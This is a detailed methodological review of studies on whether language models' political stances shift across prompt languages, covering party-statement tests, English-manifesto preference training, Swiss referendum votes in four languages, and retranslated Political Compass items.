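Each statement appears in six wordings: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite. For the statement that air traffic should be taxed more heavily, the negation would be that it should not be, and the opposite that it should be taxed less. The researchers combined each wording with twelve instructions, using six phrasings with the answer options in both orders. Some instructions asked the model whether it agreed, and others asked it to classify the statement. The model answered each prompt 30 times with some randomness, which makes 6 × 12 × 30 = 2,160 answers per statement, or 516,240 for each model in each language. A program searched each answer for key words and recorded it as agreement or disagreement.

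Six tests then measured how stable the answers were:

- The 30 answers to one prompt have to favour one side clearly. In the original version of this test, that takes about 22 of the 30.
- The model has to take the same side on the paraphrases.
- It has to change sides on the negation.
- It has to change sides on the opposite.
- Swapping the order of the answer options must not change its answer.
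- Neither must changing the phrasing of the instruction.

Weeber and colleagues kept only models that passed at least half of these tests on average. The six they kept were Microsoft's Phi-3.5 (3B), Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 23 8B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, Cohere's Command R (35B) and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The nine they dropped include Mistral 7B and all five models from Occiglot, a European open-model project. Four of the Occiglot models are bilingual, each pairing English with German, French, Spanish or Italian. Models built around one European language seem among the most likely to have learned opinions specific to it, so this requirement may have removed the best candidates for showing a difference between languages.

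The reason for the screen is that an answer that changes with the order of the options reflects the prompt rather than an opinion. Without the screen, such noise could be mistaken for a difference between languages. However, the threshold is lenient, since a model that answered at random would pass the negation, opposite and order tests about half the time. Ceron and colleagues had used a stricter rule and analysed only statements on which a model passed every test. Weeber and colleagues kept all the statements for the models that remained. Their claim that the filter "guarantees that we only analyze robust stances" is therefore too strong.

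Negation is the main difficulty. Ceron and colleagues gave six students 50 of the statements, each with its negation, its opposite and one paraphrase. The kappa between the students' answers to the originals and to the negations was -0.69 (-1 would mean they always reversed their answers). It was only -0.36 for Llama 2 70B, the most reliable model in that study, and -0.30 for GPT-3.5.

This weakness affects the scores that Weeber and colleagues report, because they average over all six wordings. Suppose a model agrees with a statement and its three paraphrases, but misses the reversal in the other two wordings and agrees with those too. If the scoring reverses those two answers, as it should, the model scores (4 - 2) / 6 = 0.33 instead of 1. This reduces the effect of a general tendency to agree, which distorted many of the compass results. But it also brings the score closer to zero when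 a model has a clear position and misreads negations, which makes any shift between languages smaller too.

### Little difference overall, more on the environment

For each policy issue, the score runs from -1 to 1:

issue score = (answers in favour of the policy - answers against it) / number of answers

If 24 of 30 answers favour environmental protection and 6 oppose it, the score is 0.6. Weeber and colleagues calculate the overall stance on a statement by reversing the sign for left-wing policies, adding up the issue scores and dividing by eight, so negative values are left-wing. Most statements concern only one or two issues, so their overall scores stay close to zero and cannot be compared with compass points.

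A regression then separates the effects of language and model. It predicts the score from the prompt language, the model, the combination of the two, and whether the statement is a translation or refers to a particular country. The baselines are English and Mixtral, the most reliable model. In overall stance, none of the other four languages differs significantly from English. The models differ far more from one another, and Mixtral is the furthest left.

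The main exception is the environment, where answers in German, Spanish and Italian favour stronger protection significantly more than answers in English do. Answers in Spanish are also slightly less supportive of law and order, but not significantly. In both cases the English answers are less left-wing, whereas Gurgurov and colleagues found that English scores were usually among the most left-libertarian. Since three languages differ from English in the same direction, the machine-translated English statements could be the cause. The regression partly supports this explanation, because answers to translated statements differ significantly from answers to statements in their original language. The 60 Swiss statements would allow a cleaner comparison, as Smartvote publishes them in German, French and Italian, but Weeber and colleagues report no separate result for them.

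The regression may also show less about languages in general than Weeber and colleagues suggest. When a regression includes combinations of language and model, the coefficient for German usually describes the difference between German and English in the reference model only, here Mixtral. The other models' differences appear in the coefficients for the combinations, some of which they report as significant. Unless they coded the variables in another way, the overall result strictly applies only to Mixtral, the most stable of the six models.

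The regression also counts every wording of a statement as a separate observation. The 72 combinations of wording and instruction are not independent evidence about a model's opinion, and treating them as independent makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The paper mentions no correction for this. The environmental exception is therefore less certain, but the overall finding is stronger, because no overall difference was significant even with the exaggerated precision.

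A second analysis treats each model separately, using one average per statement. The Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares the rankings of scores in several groups, showed significant differences between the five languages only for Command R, Aya and GPT-3.5, and only on environmental protection and the welfare state. The other models also varied on the environment and on law and order, but not significantly.

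This test can easily miss a small shift because it treats the five languages as separate groups of statements, although the statements are the same. Suppose a model's scores on the 32 environmental statements have a standard deviation of 0.7. The average scores in two languages would then have to differ by about 0.34 for the difference to be significant. If 3 of every 30 answers switched sides in German, all in the same direction, every score would rise by 0.2, and the test would probably miss it. Comparing the scores statement by statement would reveal the shift.

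The shifts in other studies are often smaller than that. Debevc and colleagues frequently found language shifts of about 0.5 to 0.8 compass points, which would be only 0.05 to 0.08 on an axis from -1 to 1. Findings of such small shifts and the null result of Weeber and colleagues could both be correct.

### Training on English manifestos

Similar scores in five languages do not prove that the opinions have a common source. A model could have learned separate opinions in each language that happen to agree, or its developer could have trained it towards the same answers in all of them. Weeber and colleagues therefore changed the opinions of two models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, using English text only. If a model stored its opinions separately for each language, only its English answers should change.

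The training text came from the Manifesto Project, in which political scientists label the sentences of party manifestos by topic. The researchers used English-language manifestos from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, South Africa, Australia and New Zealand. Two annotators matched the project's topic labels to the eight policy issues. For example, a sentence in favour of a free market economy supports a liberal economic policy and so counts as right-wing.

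They drew 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing sentences and placed each in one of the test's instructions, once with each order of the answer options, giving 20,000 examples. They then applied direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the preferred answer more likely. For the left-wing version of a model, the preferred answer was to agree with left-wing sentences and disagree with right-wing ones, and this was reversed for the right-wing version. Agreement was the preferred answer in half the examples, so a model could not succeed by learning to agree with everything.

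On most issues, the answers moved in the intended direction in all five languages. Training to the right had a much stronger effect than training to the left, probably because the models already leaned left. After training, Phi-3.5's answers did not differ significantly between languages on any issue, and Llama's differed significantly only on the welfare state, after training to the right. Weeber and colleagues show the size of the movements only in plots. When they repeated the training with sentences chosen by the Manifesto Project's own left-right index, the models moved less.

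The training did reduce the share of valid answers, especially outside English. Before training, it was 99.4 percent in English and between 95.5 and 98.1 percent in the other languages. Afterwards it was 96.3 percent in English, 90.7 in Italian, 89.7 in German, 87.0 in Spanish and 86.5 in French. The earlier figures cover all six models and the later ones only the trained models, so part of the drop may come from the choice of models. The paper's main text describes the effect on valid answers as minimal, but its appendix notes the drop and suggests that the trained models may sometimes have replied in English.

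Weeber and colleagues call the result strong evidence that opinions transfer between languages. It rules out completely separate opinions, at least in these two models, but does not show that the opinions were the same before training. If a model scored -0.4 in English and -0.6 in German, and training raised both scores by 0.5, it would then score 0.1 and -0.1, and the original gap of 0.2 would remain.

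Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models trained here, may be such a case. Its unmodified answers differed between languages, perhaps partly because many were missing, but Gurgurov and colleagues shifted its answers in several languages with an intervention derived from English texts.

The experiment also doesn't show how training in one language affects the others. English makes up most of these models' training text, and earlier research suggests that they process other languages through representations close to English. If so, training in English might affect German more than training in German would affect English. Training in any language might instead affect all the others equally. Weeber and colleagues propose testing this by training models on manifestos in other languages.

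### The check with written statements

The training used the same agree-or-disagree format as the test, so the models might have learned only to give different answers in that format. To check this, Weeber and colleagues asked the models to write short opinionated statements. They chose four issues and three pairs of opposing policies for each, such as privatization and public ownership, or rehabilitation and punitive justice. The models wrote 30 statements for each prompt, and Llama 3.1 70B rated whether each statement favoured the policy.

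On nearly all issues, the models trained to the left wrote the most left-wing texts, and the models trained to the right wrote the least left-wing ones. The training therefore affected the models' writing as well as their choice between two answers. But almost all the models still wrote texts that leaned left overall, so training to the right had only a limited effect.

The paper does not break these results down by language, and the instruction it prints is in English. The check therefore confirms that the training carried over to written text, but not that it changed German or Italian text as much as English text. Weeber and colleagues acknowledge that free-text answers may show different positions and that they did not test this at scale.

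### Other languages and newer models

All five languages have plenty of training text, and their speakers live in similar political systems. Weeber and colleagues chose them partly because statements about European policy might make little sense in another context, and partly because some of the models officially support no other languages. They accept that Chinese or Arabic could give different results, but they think models are unlikely to behave differently from English in languages with less training text.

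The results from the official compass translations do not support that expectation. Gurgurov and colleagues found that Slovenian differed from English far more often than French did, though the Slovenian translation may be partly responsible. Similar languages can also produce different scores. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found shifts between English, Spanish and French in some models. In the free-text scores from Nadeem and colleagues, the intervals for German, English, French, Spanish and Italian all overlap, but the interval for Portuguese is clearly separate from the one for Spanish.

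The effect of language may depend as much on the subject of a question as on the distance between the languages. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) compared models' responses to 36,000 requests, in English and Chinese, to write about 60 political issues. Language had more influence than whether the developer was American or Chinese on issues related to China, particularly sovereignty and human rights, but less on US governance and foreign policy. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a recent study by Labat and colleagues in which the effect of language also depended on the question. A dataset of European party statements contains few of the questions on which English and Chinese sources would disagree most.

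The six models are also old, and most are small because Weeber and colleagues wanted to save computing costs. The models' age is a reason to repeat the study with newer ones, but it does not suggest which way the result would change. In Barmettler's study of Swiss votes, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 97.9 percent of the votes, but a Mistral model did so on only 50 percent.

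### Changes that the scores would miss

Recording only agreement or disagreement removes the neutral answers that caused much of the apparent difference between German and English in the Wahl-O-Mat studies, but it also removes differences in intensity. The 30 repetitions measure how consistently a model agrees, not how strongly. A model that would choose "agree" every time in English and "strongly agree" every time in French gets the same score in both. On the Political Compass Test, changing every answer from "agree" to "strongly agree" moves the social score by almost two compass points.

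Ceron and colleagues concede that a choice between two answers may prevent models from expressing nuanced views. They checked how much detail is lost when parties' answers are reduced to agree, disagree and neutral. The distances between parties hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the full and simplified versions. This suggests that the simplification preserves broad political positions, but the check did not test whether it also preserves small shifts within one model.

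Opposite shifts can also cancel out. A model that favours both environmental protection and stricter policing more in German than in English could have the same overall stance in both languages. Weeber and colleagues address this by analysing the eight issues separately, which is how they found the environmental difference. Shifts within an issue could still cancel out, but the researchers have published all the models' responses, so comparing responses to each statement across languages would need no new tests.

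## Swiss referendums in four national languages

Weeber and colleagues could not rule out that machine-translated English statements caused the one clear difference they found. Swiss referendums avoid much of this problem because the government publishes its explanation of every proposal in German, French, Italian and Romansh. In a 2026 preprint, Barmettler, an independent researcher, used these texts to have nine models vote on 48 real proposals.

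Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals four times a year. Before each vote they receive an official booklet with a summary, background information and the arguments on both sides. Barmettler collected the 50 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026 and dropped two in which yes and no did not simply mean support and opposition. The remaining 48 include votes on a ban on face coverings, a climate law and an electronic identity card.

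Each model received the title and date of the vote and part of the booklet, and had to reply with only "yes" or "no" in the language of the prompt. Barmettler used three levels of detail: the summary alone, the summary with the background, and the full text with the arguments. He ran each prompt once, with randomness turned off, and collected 5,094 replies. He compared the languages using the summaries. Unlike the Wahl-O-Mat, a referendum has no neutral option, so a model cannot appear to shift by choosing neutral answers more often in one language.

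### What the official texts control

The translations existed before the experiment, and Swiss voters rely on them, so a slanted version would probably draw complaints. A summary is also longer than a questionnaire statement, so one badly chosen word matters less.

There is some direct evidence that the versions match. In *Voting Booklet Bias*, Egli, Mamié and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on election candidates' comments to judge whether each passage in the September 2022 booklet supported or opposed the proposal. The passages on two pension reforms leaned heavily towards yes, while those on factory farming were balanced. The results were largely the same in German, French and Italian. The classifier is too imprecise to detect small differences in wording. The study left out Romansh because the underlying model had not learned it.

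A slant common to all versions would not make a model's answers differ between languages, but it could hide such a difference by pushing the model towards the same answer in every language.

The booklets also do not control the rest of the prompt. Barmettler himself supplied one wording of the instructions in each language. He left the title and date of the vote in German, even in the French, Italian and Romansh prompts. This may have made the answers more alike across languages, and it identified the exact vote. A good translation cannot make up for a model's weak command of a language. This may matter for Romansh, which has only about 60,000 regular speakers.

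### Agreement across the four languages

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost all the German summaries, which left eight models. The table shows, as percentages, how often each model gave the same answer in all languages, how often it answered yes in each one, and how often its German answer matched the result of the real vote.

| Model | Same answer in all languages | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh | Matched the result |
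|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 46 | 97.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8 | 50 | 46 | 50 | 48 | 95.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3 | 45 | 52 | 51 | 46 | 85.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3 | 6 | 17 | 10 | 13 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2 | 54 | 60 | 56 | 58 | 69.6 |
| Command A | 77.1 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 54 | 79.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3 | 65 | 54 | 94 | 58 | 72.9 |
| Mistral Large | 50.0 | 17 | 19 | 38 | 82 | 70.8 |

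Some of the disagreement between languages may have little to do with language. When Barmettler changed the amount of detail instead of the language, the models gave the same answer at all three levels on 81 to 96 percent of the votes. For Qwen, Grok, DeepSeek and Command A, changing the language may affect the answers little more than adding a few paragraphs does. Llama and Mistral are clearly less consistent across languages.

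Barmettler also compared the languages in pairs with McNemar's test. The test uses only the votes on which a model's answers in the two languages differ, and checks whether the changes go mostly in one direction, so opposite changes cancel out. After correction for the number of tests, 7 of the 48 comparisons were significant. Three were for Llama, all involving Italian, and four were for Mistral.

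In both models, language mainly changes how readily they answer yes. Llama answered yes to 45 of the 48 proposals in Italian but only 26 in French. That difference accounts for at least 19 of the 20 votes on which its answers were inconsistent. Since it rejected only three proposals in Italian, it must have accepted nearly all of both the progressive and the conservative ones. Llama's Italian answers have no clear political direction, although Barmettler writes that language changes the "effective politics" of these models. The answers look more like the general tendency to agree that distorted many scores on the Political Compass Test.

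Mistral mostly answered no in German and yes in Romansh. Only about 28 of its Romansh answers were usable, and 23 of those were yes. It answered yes to just 8 proposals in German, so at least 15 of its Romansh answers must conflict with its German ones. Barmettler leaves refusals out of the comparison, which means that on many proposals only three of Mistral's answers could disagree, so its 50 percent agreement rate is, if anything, too high.

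### How a habit of saying no affects agreement

In German, Grok answered yes to 3 proposals and Mistral to 8. To test whether this reflected a political preference, Barmettler separated the 23 proposals where yes was the progressive answer from the 17 where it was the conservative one. Grok rejected 91 percent of the progressive proposals and 94 percent of the conservative ones, while Mistral rejected 78 and 88 percent. Neither difference is significant, and he concludes that the two models are biased against change rather than toward the left or right.

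The models' answers did depend somewhat on the proposal. The published percentages imply that 22 of the 48 proposals passed, including every one that Grok or Mistral accepted in German. Mistral accepted eight, and the chance that eight proposals picked at random would all have passed is less than one in a thousand. The models may have accepted these proposals on their merits, or because the training data included the results.

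A tendency to say no in every language makes a model look consistent. If Grok ignored the proposals and answered at random, saying no at the rates in the table, it would still give the same answer in all four languages on about 61 percent of the votes. For Qwen, which says yes about half the time, the same calculation gives 12 percent. Both models actually gave the same answer in all four languages on 83.3 percent of the votes, which is much stronger evidence of stable opinions for Qwen than for Grok. A tendency to say no in only some languages, as with Mistral, lowers agreement.

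### Remembered results

GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all languages on 47 of the 48 votes, and its German answers matched the real result on 47. Claude also scored high on both measures. The training data of both models probably included news reports about many of these votes. A model that recalls the result of a vote and answers accordingly will give the same answer in any language.

Siding with the government would not be enough to produce such a record. DeepSeek agreed with the government's recommendation on 89 percent of the votes but matched the result on only 70 percent.

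Barmettler considers memory the most serious problem for his comparison with the referendum results, but not for his comparison of languages. He argues that memory would make answers consistent, and the answers from Llama and Mistral were not. This is a reasonable defence of the shifts in those two models, but it doesn't help with GPT-5.4 and Claude, because memory would produce the high agreement they showed.

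He also checked whether models did worse on votes held after their release, and found no significant drop. Command A matched 80 percent of the earlier results and 75 percent of the later ones, while Llama matched 75 and 62.5 percent. But each model, both from spring 2025, had only eight later votes, so one answer changes the score by 12.5 percentage points. The set of votes ends in March 2026, so it includes almost no later votes for a model as new as GPT-5.4. Asking the models the same questions before a vote would settle this question.

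### The divide between German- and French-speaking cantons

German-speaking and French-speaking cantons often vote differently on European integration, welfare and the army, a divide known as the *Röstigraben*. If a model inferred the user's region from the prompt language, its French and German answers should differ on the proposals that divide the cantons.

Barmettler found no sign of this. The correlation between the gap in the cantons' votes and the gap in the models' answers was -0.23, the opposite of the expected direction and not significant (p = 0.11). He left out the bilingual cantons, but including them hardly changed the result. With 48 votes, the test had only about a 55 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. The more consistent models also changed too few answers between German and French for any pattern to show. The result therefore rules out close imitation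 of the divide but not weak imitation.

### Refusals depend on language and length

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the German summaries but only 54 percent of the Romansh ones. With the full German text, its refusals fell to 13 percent. Grok, by contrast, refused less than 9 percent of the summaries in any language, but 50 to 73 percent of the two longer versions in French and 22 to 27 percent in German. Mistral refused 42 percent of the Romansh summaries.

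Barmettler interprets this as a weakness of safety filters, which a user can get past by adding context or switching language. Speakers of a minority language may get an answer where others do not, or the reverse. However, his program also counted ambiguous replies and replies of several paragraphs as refusals, so some of these cases may be long or badly formed answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers in a Washington Post test, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Such replies would count as refusals in the Swiss study.

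Refusals also depend on the type of request. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) had the smaller Gemini 3 Flash recommend a party to 6,022 German survey respondents based on their policy views. They found that the chatbots they tried would usually name a party when pressed. Barmettler had to exclude the same model from his other experiment because it refused a quarter of the questions. A refusal rate measured with yes-or-no questions may therefore be a poor guide to how often users get political advice.

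### Left on Smartvote, centrist on referendums

That other experiment used the Smartvote questionnaire for the 2023 parliamentary election. Barmettler gave its 75 questions to 72 models and kept 66. He dropped eight budget questions from the analysis and compared the remaining answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The four possible answers count as 0, 25, 75 and 100, and the agreement score is:

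agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²)

If a model answers "rather yes" to a question and a politician answers "rather no", their answers differ by 50 points, but they still score 75 percent on that question.

On Smartvote, most models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. For referendums, Barmettler compared the models' answers with the parties' official recommendations, and five of the eight models agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. Average agreement was lower than on Smartvote by 37 points for the Social Democrats and 33 for the Greens, but by only 6 for the centre-right FDP. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, since a yes-or-no vote gives no credit for near agreement, but that alone would not explain why agreement fell so much more for the left-wing parties.

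Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a concrete law has drawbacks. The left parties more often recommend change, so a model that rejects more proposals will agree with them less, even if it has not moved to the right. But the contrast between abstract and concrete questions is less sharp than he suggests. One Smartvote question is about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. He also supplied arguments for and against with every Smartvote question, while the referendum summaries contained none.

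Memorized referendum results could also produce the shift, although Barmettler rules this out. A model that reproduced the results would appear to agree most with the parties that win most often. GPT-5.4 matched all but one of the results, so its agreement with each party must be close to that party's success rate in referendums.

He gave Smartvote in German only, so the study cannot show whether the left-wing result holds in the other three languages.

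### Newer models

Barmettler appears to have tested the newest models of any study that asks the same left-right political questions in several languages. The newest model in the questionnaire study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues is GPT-5.2. *We're Cooked!* (2026) includes newer models, among them DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, but it tests which languages models associate with conflicts, not whether models lean left or right. It places a request to translate a recipe in the context of a conflict and records which language each model translates into. All eight models often chose Russian when the prompt was in another language of the former Soviet Union. The number of combinations of prompt and output language ranged from 11 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 42 for GLM-5.

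Other tests of recent models don't report comparisons between languages. In the Washington Post test, 80 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 70 percent of DeepSeek V4 Pro's contained only left-leaning arguments. By contrast, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that every model except Grok usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, based on about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. The two tests differ in country, models and scoring, so they don't show that the models are more centrist in Swedish.

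Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, deliberately excluded language as a factor. They collected 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries and translated the non-English ones into English before asking models to support or oppose each post.

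## English, Spanish and French with a second translation

Barmettler relied on official translations. In October 2026, Levy Yeyati and colleagues replaced the official translations of the Political Compass Test with new ones and checked whether the shifts between languages remained. They also reworded the statements within each language and repeated the comparison with a different questionnaire.

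### What measurement invariance requires

Survey researchers define measurement invariance through a statistical model of each statement. In its simplest form:

expected answer = intercept + loading × position

The position is the respondent's underlying attitude. The loading is how strongly the answer depends on that attitude, and the intercept is how readily someone at position zero agrees. A questionnaire is invariant if each statement has the same intercept and loading in every language. If the Spanish version of a statement about spanking uses a harsher word for it, Spanish respondents will agree less often than English respondents who hold the same views, so the statement has a lower intercept in Spanish. Survey researchers call this differential item functioning. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by King and colleagues on the problem in comparative political surveys.

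A formal test fits the statistical model to many respondents in each language and checks whether it describes the data well enough with equal intercepts and loadings across languages. Five language models are too few for that, and repeated runs of one model are not separate respondents. Changing the questionnaire is a more practical check.

### Five models, four runs each

The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, and Mistral Large. Each model took the official English, Spanish and French versions of the test four times. It received every statement in a separate request, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

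The researchers allowed some randomness in the answers because four runs without it would give nearly the same result, leaving no way to measure chance variation. They had turned randomness off in *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), an earlier working paper published in April. When no political identity was assigned, the Spanish shifts were in the same direction in the April and October tests for every model and axis, except that Qwen's economic shift was slightly to the left in April and zero in October.

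The researchers used a bootstrap, as Nadeem and colleagues did, to see whether a shift depends on a few statements. They recalculated each shift for 10,000 random draws of the statements on its axis. Mistral scores 1.72 points further left in Spanish than in English, and in 95 percent of the draws the shift was between 0.66 and 2.94 points to the left. GPT-4o scores 0.94 points further left in French than in English, but its 95 percent interval runs from 3.69 points to the left to 2.13 points to the right, so this shift depends heavily on which statements the test contains.

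The Political Compass statements are a fixed set, not a random sample, so these intervals are not margins of error in the usual sense. The researchers measured chance variation separately by calculating each shift for each of the four runs. Every shift whose 95 percent interval excludes zero was more than twice as large as its standard deviation across the runs.

Five models, two axes and three pairs of languages give 30 shifts. For 13 of them, the 90 percent interval excludes zero. These 13 shifts are called robust below, although for two of them a 95 percent interval would include zero.

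### The scores and the order of the models

The table gives each model's economic and social coordinates with the official questionnaires.

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | -5.65, -3.87 | -3.53, -3.23 | -0.87, 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | -5.68, -5.28 | -5.75, -6.74 | -6.62, -7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | -5.71, -6.09 | -5.81, -6.67 | -7.43, -6.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 | -6.28, -6.03 | -6.28, -6.44 | -5.96, -6.65 |
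| Mistral Large | -4.87, -5.35 | -6.59, -6.55 | -6.18, -7.39 |

GPT-3.5 scores 4.8 points further right and 4.2 points less libertarian in French than in English. Its French score is the only one of the fifteen outside the libertarian left. Yuksel and colleagues had also found that ChatGPT scored further right and less libertarian in French. In Spanish, however, their ChatGPT scored further left than in English, while GPT-3.5 scores further right here. Qwen's scores hardly change between languages, and none of its shifts is robust.

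The three OpenAI models score within 0.07 points of one another on the economic axis in English. In French, GPT-5.2 scores 6.6 points further left than GPT-3.5, a third of the axis. The test language therefore determines whether OpenAI's models appear to have kept the same economic position over three generations or moved far to the left.

The five models form ten pairs. Between English and Spanish, four pairs change order on the economic axis and four on the social axis. Between English and French, four change order on the economic axis and five on the social axis. If the rankings in different languages were unrelated, five of the ten pairs would change order on average, so the English ranking of these models is a poor guide to their rankings in Spanish and French.

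The rankings change easily, partly because the models' scores are close together. In English, the average gap between two models on the economic axis is only 0.58 points. In Spanish, the four newer models are within 0.31 points of one another on the social axis, so their order means little. The four economic reversals in Spanish are more convincing because they all involve Mistral, which moves from the furthest right of the five models to the furthest left. Three of them also occur with the new Spanish translation.

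### Spanish statements with a changed meaning

Before looking at any answers, the researchers compared all 62 official Spanish statements with the English originals and flagged ten whose meaning had changed. When the sizes of all the statements' contributions to the Spanish shifts are added up, ignoring direction, these ten account for 17 percent of the total on the economic axis and 22 percent on the social axis, only slightly more than their 16 percent share of the questionnaire. Removing them does not reverse any robust shift between Spanish and English.

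Other statements contribute more, with the top five accounting for 57 percent of the total on the economic axis and 38 percent on the social axis. If all statements contributed equally, these shares would be 28 and 12 percent. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, some of these statements also differ in substance between English and Spanish. Only some of them are among the ten flagged in advance.

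The April working paper lists how much each statement contributed to the shift in scores, averaged over tests with and without an assigned political identity. In Spanish, the statement that good parents sometimes have to spank their children moved all five models in the libertarian direction. For GPT-4o, it contributed 0.19 points to a total social shift of 0.33. This is likely a translation effect rather than a change in one model, since a harsher Spanish verb could affect every model in this way.

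In Spanish, GPT-5.2's response to the statement that the rich are too highly taxed moved its economic score 0.36 points to the right, more than its total economic shift of 0.32. The same statement moved no other model by more than 0.07 points. A mistranslation would probably have affected several models, so this looks more like a peculiarity of GPT-5.2.

### New translations by DeepL

For the first check, the researchers used DeepL to translate the English questionnaire into Spanish and French. The new Spanish wording differs from the official one in 55 of the 62 statements. The next table compares the language shifts found using the official versions, the DeepL versions and the paraphrases from the second check. Positive numbers mean answers were further right or less libertarian than in English, and bold marks robust shifts.

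| Model | Spanish, official | Spanish, DeepL | Spanish, paraphrased | French, official | French, DeepL | French, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Economic axis* | | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | **2.13** | **2.66** | -0.03 | **4.78** | **5.63** | **2.59** |
| GPT-4o | -0.06 | -0.63 | **-1.91** | -0.94 | **-1.92** | -2.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | -0.09 | 0.25 | **-1.03** | **-1.72** | **-1.63** | **-3.06** |
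| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | 0.59 | **-1.47** | 0.31 | -0.47 | -0.50 |
| Mistral Large | **-1.72** | -1.19 | **-1.56** | -1.31 | **-1.75** | -1.53 |
| *Social axis* | | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.33 | -0.73 | **4.18** | **3.49** | **3.82** |
| GPT-4o | **-1.46** | **-1.37** | **-1.41** | **-2.41** | **-2.00** | **-2.42** |
| GPT-5.2 | -0.58 | -0.24 | -0.19 | **-0.83** | **-0.99** | -0.19 |
| Qwen-2.5 | -0.41 | -0.32 | **-1.26** | -0.63 | **-1.00** | -0.31 |
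| Mistral Large | **-1.21** | **-1.32** | **-1.23** | **-2.04** | **-2.27** | **-1.67** |

Of the 13 robust shifts, 12 keep their direction and remain robust with the DeepL versions. Mistral's economic shift in Spanish is still to the left, but it falls from 1.72 to 1.19 points and is no longer robust. Another six shifts become robust. The official translations therefore cannot be the only cause of the differences between languages. Helwe and colleagues, who used Google Translate, also found that GPT-4o scored further left and more libertarian in French than in English.

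The researchers also report that the shifts under the two translations correlate at 0.94 or higher on both axes. Each correlation compares only five models, and GPT-3.5's shifts are far from those of the other four. When recalculated without GPT-3.5, the economic correlation for Spanish falls from 0.94 to 0.79, and the remaining correlation depends mostly on Mistral. The economic correlation for French falls to 0.85. The social correlations stay high without GPT-3.5, at 0.97 for Spanish and 0.94 for French.

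Subtracting the same English scores from both sets of results also raises the correlations, because an English score that is too low by chance makes the official and DeepL shifts too high by the same amount. Comparing the official and DeepL scores within one language is a more direct test. The following averages, recomputed from the published shifts, use absolute values and leave out GPT-3.5.

| Average change in score, four newer models | Economic | Social |
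|---|---|---|
| From English to official Spanish | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| From official Spanish to DeepL Spanish | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| From English to official French | 1.07 | 1.48 |
| From official French to DeepL French | 0.57 | 0.29 |

For these four models, replacing the Spanish translation with a second one changes the economic score as much as switching from English to Spanish does. Some of that change may be due to chance, since the researchers ran the DeepL versions in separate sessions. In both Spanish and French, the choice of translation changes the social score far less than the choice of language does.

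### Paraphrased statements

In the second check, the researchers used DeepL to translate each official version into German and back. This changed the wording of 53 English, 57 Spanish and 59 French statements. They chose a mechanical method to limit their own influence on the wording, so nobody selected the paraphrases for having the same meaning as the originals.

Of the 13 robust shifts, 11 remain robust in the same direction. One of the two that disappear is GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish, which falls from 2.13 points to almost zero. With the paraphrases, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Qwen also score robustly further left in Spanish than in English, which only Mistral does with the official wording.

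The new shifts probably come from the English paraphrases. Unlike the DeepL check, this check also replaced the English version, and four models scored between 0.9 and 2.5 points further right on economics with the paraphrased English than with the original. If a model's English score moves right while its Spanish score stays the same, the Spanish score appears to have moved left.

The comparison between Spanish and French supports this explanation because it doesn't involve English. On the economic axis, paraphrasing changed the gap between Spanish and French by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 1.3 points for Spanish and English and 1.1 for French and English.

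It is unclear which English version gives the more typical result. Translating the statements into German and back may have distorted some of them, or it may have removed loaded phrasing that made left-wing answers more attractive. In the second case, the official English questionnaire would be the unusual one. The DeepL check could not reveal this because it compared both Spanish translations with the same English original.

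Answers to individual statements in the original and paraphrased English correlate at 0.81 to 0.95, depending on the model, but a high correlation does not rule out a shift in the overall score. A model can agree with and reject the same statements in both versions while small changes in one direction add up to a shift of two points.

### A shift in the libertarian direction

Language does not move all five models in the same direction, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues stress, but the four newer ones all score more libertarian on the social axis in Spanish and French than in English. This holds with the official wording, the DeepL translations and the paraphrases. All 24 differences are in this direction, though many are small and they are not independent of one another. By contrast, English was usually among the most libertarian languages in the tests by Yuksel and colleagues and by Gurgurov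 and colleagues.

GPT-4o's 2.4-point move in French could mean that it completely reversed about five social answers, or that about 24 answers became firmer without changing sides, for example from "disagree" to "strongly disagree" on authoritarian statements. The published coordinates are consistent with both.

The wording of the answer options could explain firmer answers. If the French labels for the two strongest answers sound milder than the English ones, models will choose those answers more readily in French. The new translations and paraphrases changed the statements but apparently not the instructions, so a problem with the labels would have shifted the answers in the same way in all three versions. Other researchers have directly tested how prompt wording and answer order affect the answers.

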